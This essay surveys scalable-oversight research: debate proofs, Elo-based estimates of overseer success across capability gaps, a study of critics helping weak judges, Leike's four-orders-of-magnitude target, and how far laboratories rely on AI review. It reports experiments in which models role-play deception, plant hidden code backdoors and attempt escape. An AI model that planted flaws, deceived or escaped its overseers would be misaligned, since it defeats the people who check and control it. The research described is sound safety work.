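Such a proof is of little use if the honest debater needs an impossible amount of computing power. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this problem in 2023 by designing debates in which the honest side needs only polynomial computing time, which grows fairly slowly with the size of the problem. In these debates, a dishonest side gains nothing from having exponentially more computing time.

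The best-known objection is that debates can contain obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the false step. In 2025, the same three researchers proposed a different form of debate to reduce this risk.

Even a proof without that gap would apply only to debaters who play their best strategy and a judge who meets the proof's assumptions. Developers would still have to find out whether training produces such debaters and whether human judges meet those assumptions. Buhl and colleagues (2025), cited by Elasky and colleagues, sketch a *safety case* (a structured argument that a system is safe) in which they argue that debate training leads to honest models. Their argument also assumes that training settles on the right strategy and that the models explore enough alternatives to find it.

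### The odds at a given capability gap

Regulators of dangerous technology usually set numerical limits. The United States, for example, wants fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours of flight, according to *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes quantifying oversight too, by estimating the probability that an overseer succeeds against a model that is more capable by a stated amount.

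"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it, and measures their skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating in this game is O and the model's is M, the overseer wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^((M − O)/400)). Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer who is 400 points behind wins 1 game in 11, or about 9%.

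The researchers had various language models play each other at four games and worked out how a model's rating in each role depended on its general ability. They measured general ability by the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. The relationship matters because some games favour the overseer. If attacking is hard and defending is easy, an overseer with much less general ability than its opponent might still win most of the time.

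They also considered *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, but the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage over attackers of equal ability, and each point of general ability adds one point in the game. A single step then has a 50% chance of success. With one model halfway between them, each of the two steps has a 76% chance, and both succeed 58% of the time. Adding a third step would lower the chance that all succeed to about 56%.

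For their own four games, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of steps:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
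| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The 51.7% success rate in debate is far higher than the rates in the other games but barely better than chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would win half of the debates. The success rates fall further against stronger systems, settling at about 50% in debate.

These figures come from lines fitted to the results, not from actual games of nested oversight. The calculation treats the steps as independent, although one overseer's mistake could easily affect the next. The models were also only following instructions to deceive. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers won more often mainly because their programs worked, not because the flaws in them were harder to spot, so the success rate in that game partly measures programming skill.

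The standard is incomplete until it specifies what probability of success is high enough, which depends on how often the overseer will face the test. Engels and colleagues give a formula for repeated risks. If each round of oversight succeeds 99% of the time and one failure means permanent loss of control, the chance of no failures drops to about half after 69 rounds.

### Debate as a source of rewards

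Elasky and colleagues studied whether debate helps a weaker model give a stronger one accurate rewards. In May 2026 they reported tests with five pairs of models on difficult programming problems and on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, gave a solution and argued for it. Another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, and the researchers compared its verdicts with ground truth. The main comparison, called *consultancy*, had no critic.

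They scored judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the pairs and made no difference for the other two. The main benefit for those three pairs was that the share of wrong solutions the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This is especially useful in training, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

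The pairs that benefited were those in which the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. When the judge was gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, it did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from tests without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those from tests with one. With only five pairs, the researchers can't rule out that some broader difference in ability explains the result.

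Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This means developers can spend less, but it also makes the results less relevant to the theory of debate, where repeated exchanges let a weak judge settle a question too large to check.

The judges that benefited scored within about 3 points of the critic, so a developer who trusted the critic could have asked it for the labels directly. A separate judge would be useful if the critic might lie. But the critic in this study was free to give its own assessment, so the experiment doesn't show how well the judge would resist a dishonest one.

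The study is good evidence that a critique can improve a training signal. It doesn't show that debate solves scalable oversight by any of the standards above, because nobody trained a model on the improved rewards and all the problems had answers that a program could check. The researchers hope the same method will help with work such as designing experiments, but they haven't tested it there.

### A target of four orders of magnitude

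Leike aims only to align models with up to about four orders of magnitude (10,000 times) more effective pretraining compute than a human-level model. He thinks this might take two or three rounds of recursive reward modelling. He puts superintelligence more than ten orders of magnitude beyond human level, and would leave aligning it to an automated alignment researcher within the four-order range.

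He also gives a reason why four may be too few. Models have a different mix of skills from people. At the time, GPT-4 could beat anyone at a trivia quiz but lost to most educated people at arithmetic. A model that was better than human researchers even at its weakest relevant tasks would probably be far better at many others, so it might be beyond the range that developers had learned to oversee.

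The plan also relies on people being able to judge alignment research that they couldn't have produced. Leike says he probably wouldn't have thought of the weak-to-strong approach, but his team quickly saw that it was worth pursuing once Collin Burns suggested it. In earlier work on InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, OpenAI found that the difference between how well its workers could judge answers and how well they could write them was equivalent to two to three orders of magnitude of pretraining compute.

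This is some reason for optimism, but it is easier to tell that an idea is promising than that a finished solution is safe. People would have to tell whether the solution was safe before they handed control to the automated researcher's successors.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends a similar limit. If people are going to let AI systems develop their own successors and make strategic decisions, it argues, they should use systems only slightly more capable than safety work requires. Those systems must not be scheming against people, and must be competent and well-intentioned even on messy tasks that are hard to check. Limiting their ability should make this easier to judge, but doesn't remove the need to judge it.

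### When 85% is close to 90%

Suppose an experiment finds that laypeople answer 60% of questions correctly, a model alone answers 75%, laypeople with AI help answer 85%, and experts answer 90%. The assisted laypeople beat both the model and themselves without help, and close 25 of the 30 points between laypeople and experts. Here is how that result fares under the seven standards:

| Standard | Does the result meet it? |
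|---|---|
| A few judgements train a model as well as full judgement | Can't say, because nobody trained a model |
| Assisted non-experts match experts | No, they fall 5 points short |
| PGR reaches 1 | Can't say, for lack of a trained student and a ceiling |
| Feedback equals that of a fully informed, fully reflective person | No, if such a person would do at least as well as the experts |
| A proof that honest answers win | Can't say, because a test score proves no theorem |
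| A high probability of success at a stated capability gap | Can't say until someone measures the gap and chooses a threshold |
| Good enough to align an automated alignment researcher | Can't say, because the model is still below expert level |

The 25 points out of 30 measure how much the help improved the supervisor. This is not a PGR of 0.83, because PGR measures what a student learns from a supervisor's labels. A student trained on the laypeople's answers could score above or below 85%.

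The 5-point gap between laypeople and experts may matter more than it seems to. Laypeople get 15 of every 100 answers wrong and experts get 10 wrong, so laypeople make 50% more mistakes. But with only 100 questions for each group, the gap could easily be due to chance. Researchers who want to claim that non-experts match experts should state in advance the largest difference they would accept, and test enough questions to detect anything larger.

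Oversight may also explain little of the result. If each question has four choices, someone who scores 60% may know 47% of the answers and guess the rest. Accepting the model's answer to the questions they don't know would bring them to about 87%, more than the 85% in the experiment. If there are only two choices, the same person may know just 20% of the answers, and the same strategy would bring them to 80%. The remaining 5 points needed to reach 85% might then come from catching some of the model's mistakes.

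### Where no expert knows the answer

Only a proof could show that a method works at every capability level. Experiments can cover only the models that researchers have, and estimates by Engels and colleagues suggest that oversight gets harder as the capability gap between overseer and model grows. A claim that a method works up to a stated level seems more useful to developers, because they can test it on models just below that level. But relying on the claim commits them to stopping at that level or finding a better method before they go on. They also need to notice when a model has passed the level, which is difficult if its skills are as uneven as Leike expects.

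Nobody can run a sandwiching test on a model slightly more capable than the best experts, because no one can form the top layer. Cotra considers this case in an appendix. She starts by assuming that whatever helped less capable people match more capable ones will probably keep working, provided that the tools did not inadvertently include expertise and that similar tools worked in many subjects. This assumption is reasonable, but it is an extrapolation, and the method might stop working just when it can no longer be checked.

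Developers can sometimes create test cases whose correct answers they know even when the overseer can't work them out. Backdoor Code required the attacking model to supply an input that made its altered program give a wrong result. Running the program could then confirm that the flaw was real, even if no person or model could find it by reading the code. A developer could use a very capable model to plant flaws like these and count how many its overseers caught. If they caught all of 300, the developer could be about 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 1 in 100 flaws of the same kind. The test doesn't measure how well overseers catch kinds of flaw that the planting model failed to find or withheld.

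Leike mentions that developers might still check rare cases with extremely expensive procedures, such as having a large team study one answer for months. For some questions, they could wait for the outcome. Many people would also look for contradictions in a model's answers, which is how some of the successful participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study noticed that the model was wrong. The researchers warn that this would probably fail against a model that was good at deceiving people, or one whose false beliefs were consistent with each other.

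None of these checks can replace an expert who knows the answer. They can show that a method fails, and if a method passes many of them, that is a reason to trust it somewhat more. For work far beyond every expert, the developer must rely on a proof, if one exists, or take the leap of faith that Leike dislikes.

### Whether laboratories use these methods

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) states that there is "no documented case" of frontier laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production. It gives no source, though a claim that something is undocumented is hard to source. A laboratory could also use debate or recursive reward modelling in training without disclosing it.

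Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as a protocol. The paper has just quoted the 2022 definition and mentioned progress in limited scenarios, so the word probably refers to methods such as debate. On that reading, the claim is plausible. The nearest thing to a counterexample is Anthropic's trial of a weak-to-strong technique on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, but that was an experiment and produced no clear improvement.

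If any use of AI to help people judge AI counts, the claim is wrong, and the paper itself contains evidence against it. It cites Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. He describes a stage of AI adoption in which automatic reviews check the work and people step in only for exceptions, and he places Anthropic at that stage. The paper also quotes an OpenAI researcher who writes under the name roon and says that people there have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced. Roon says people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier.

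Those laboratories adopted AI review because there was too much output for people to read. The descriptions don't include error rates for the reviewing models, so they aren't evidence that the reviews would meet any of the seven standards.
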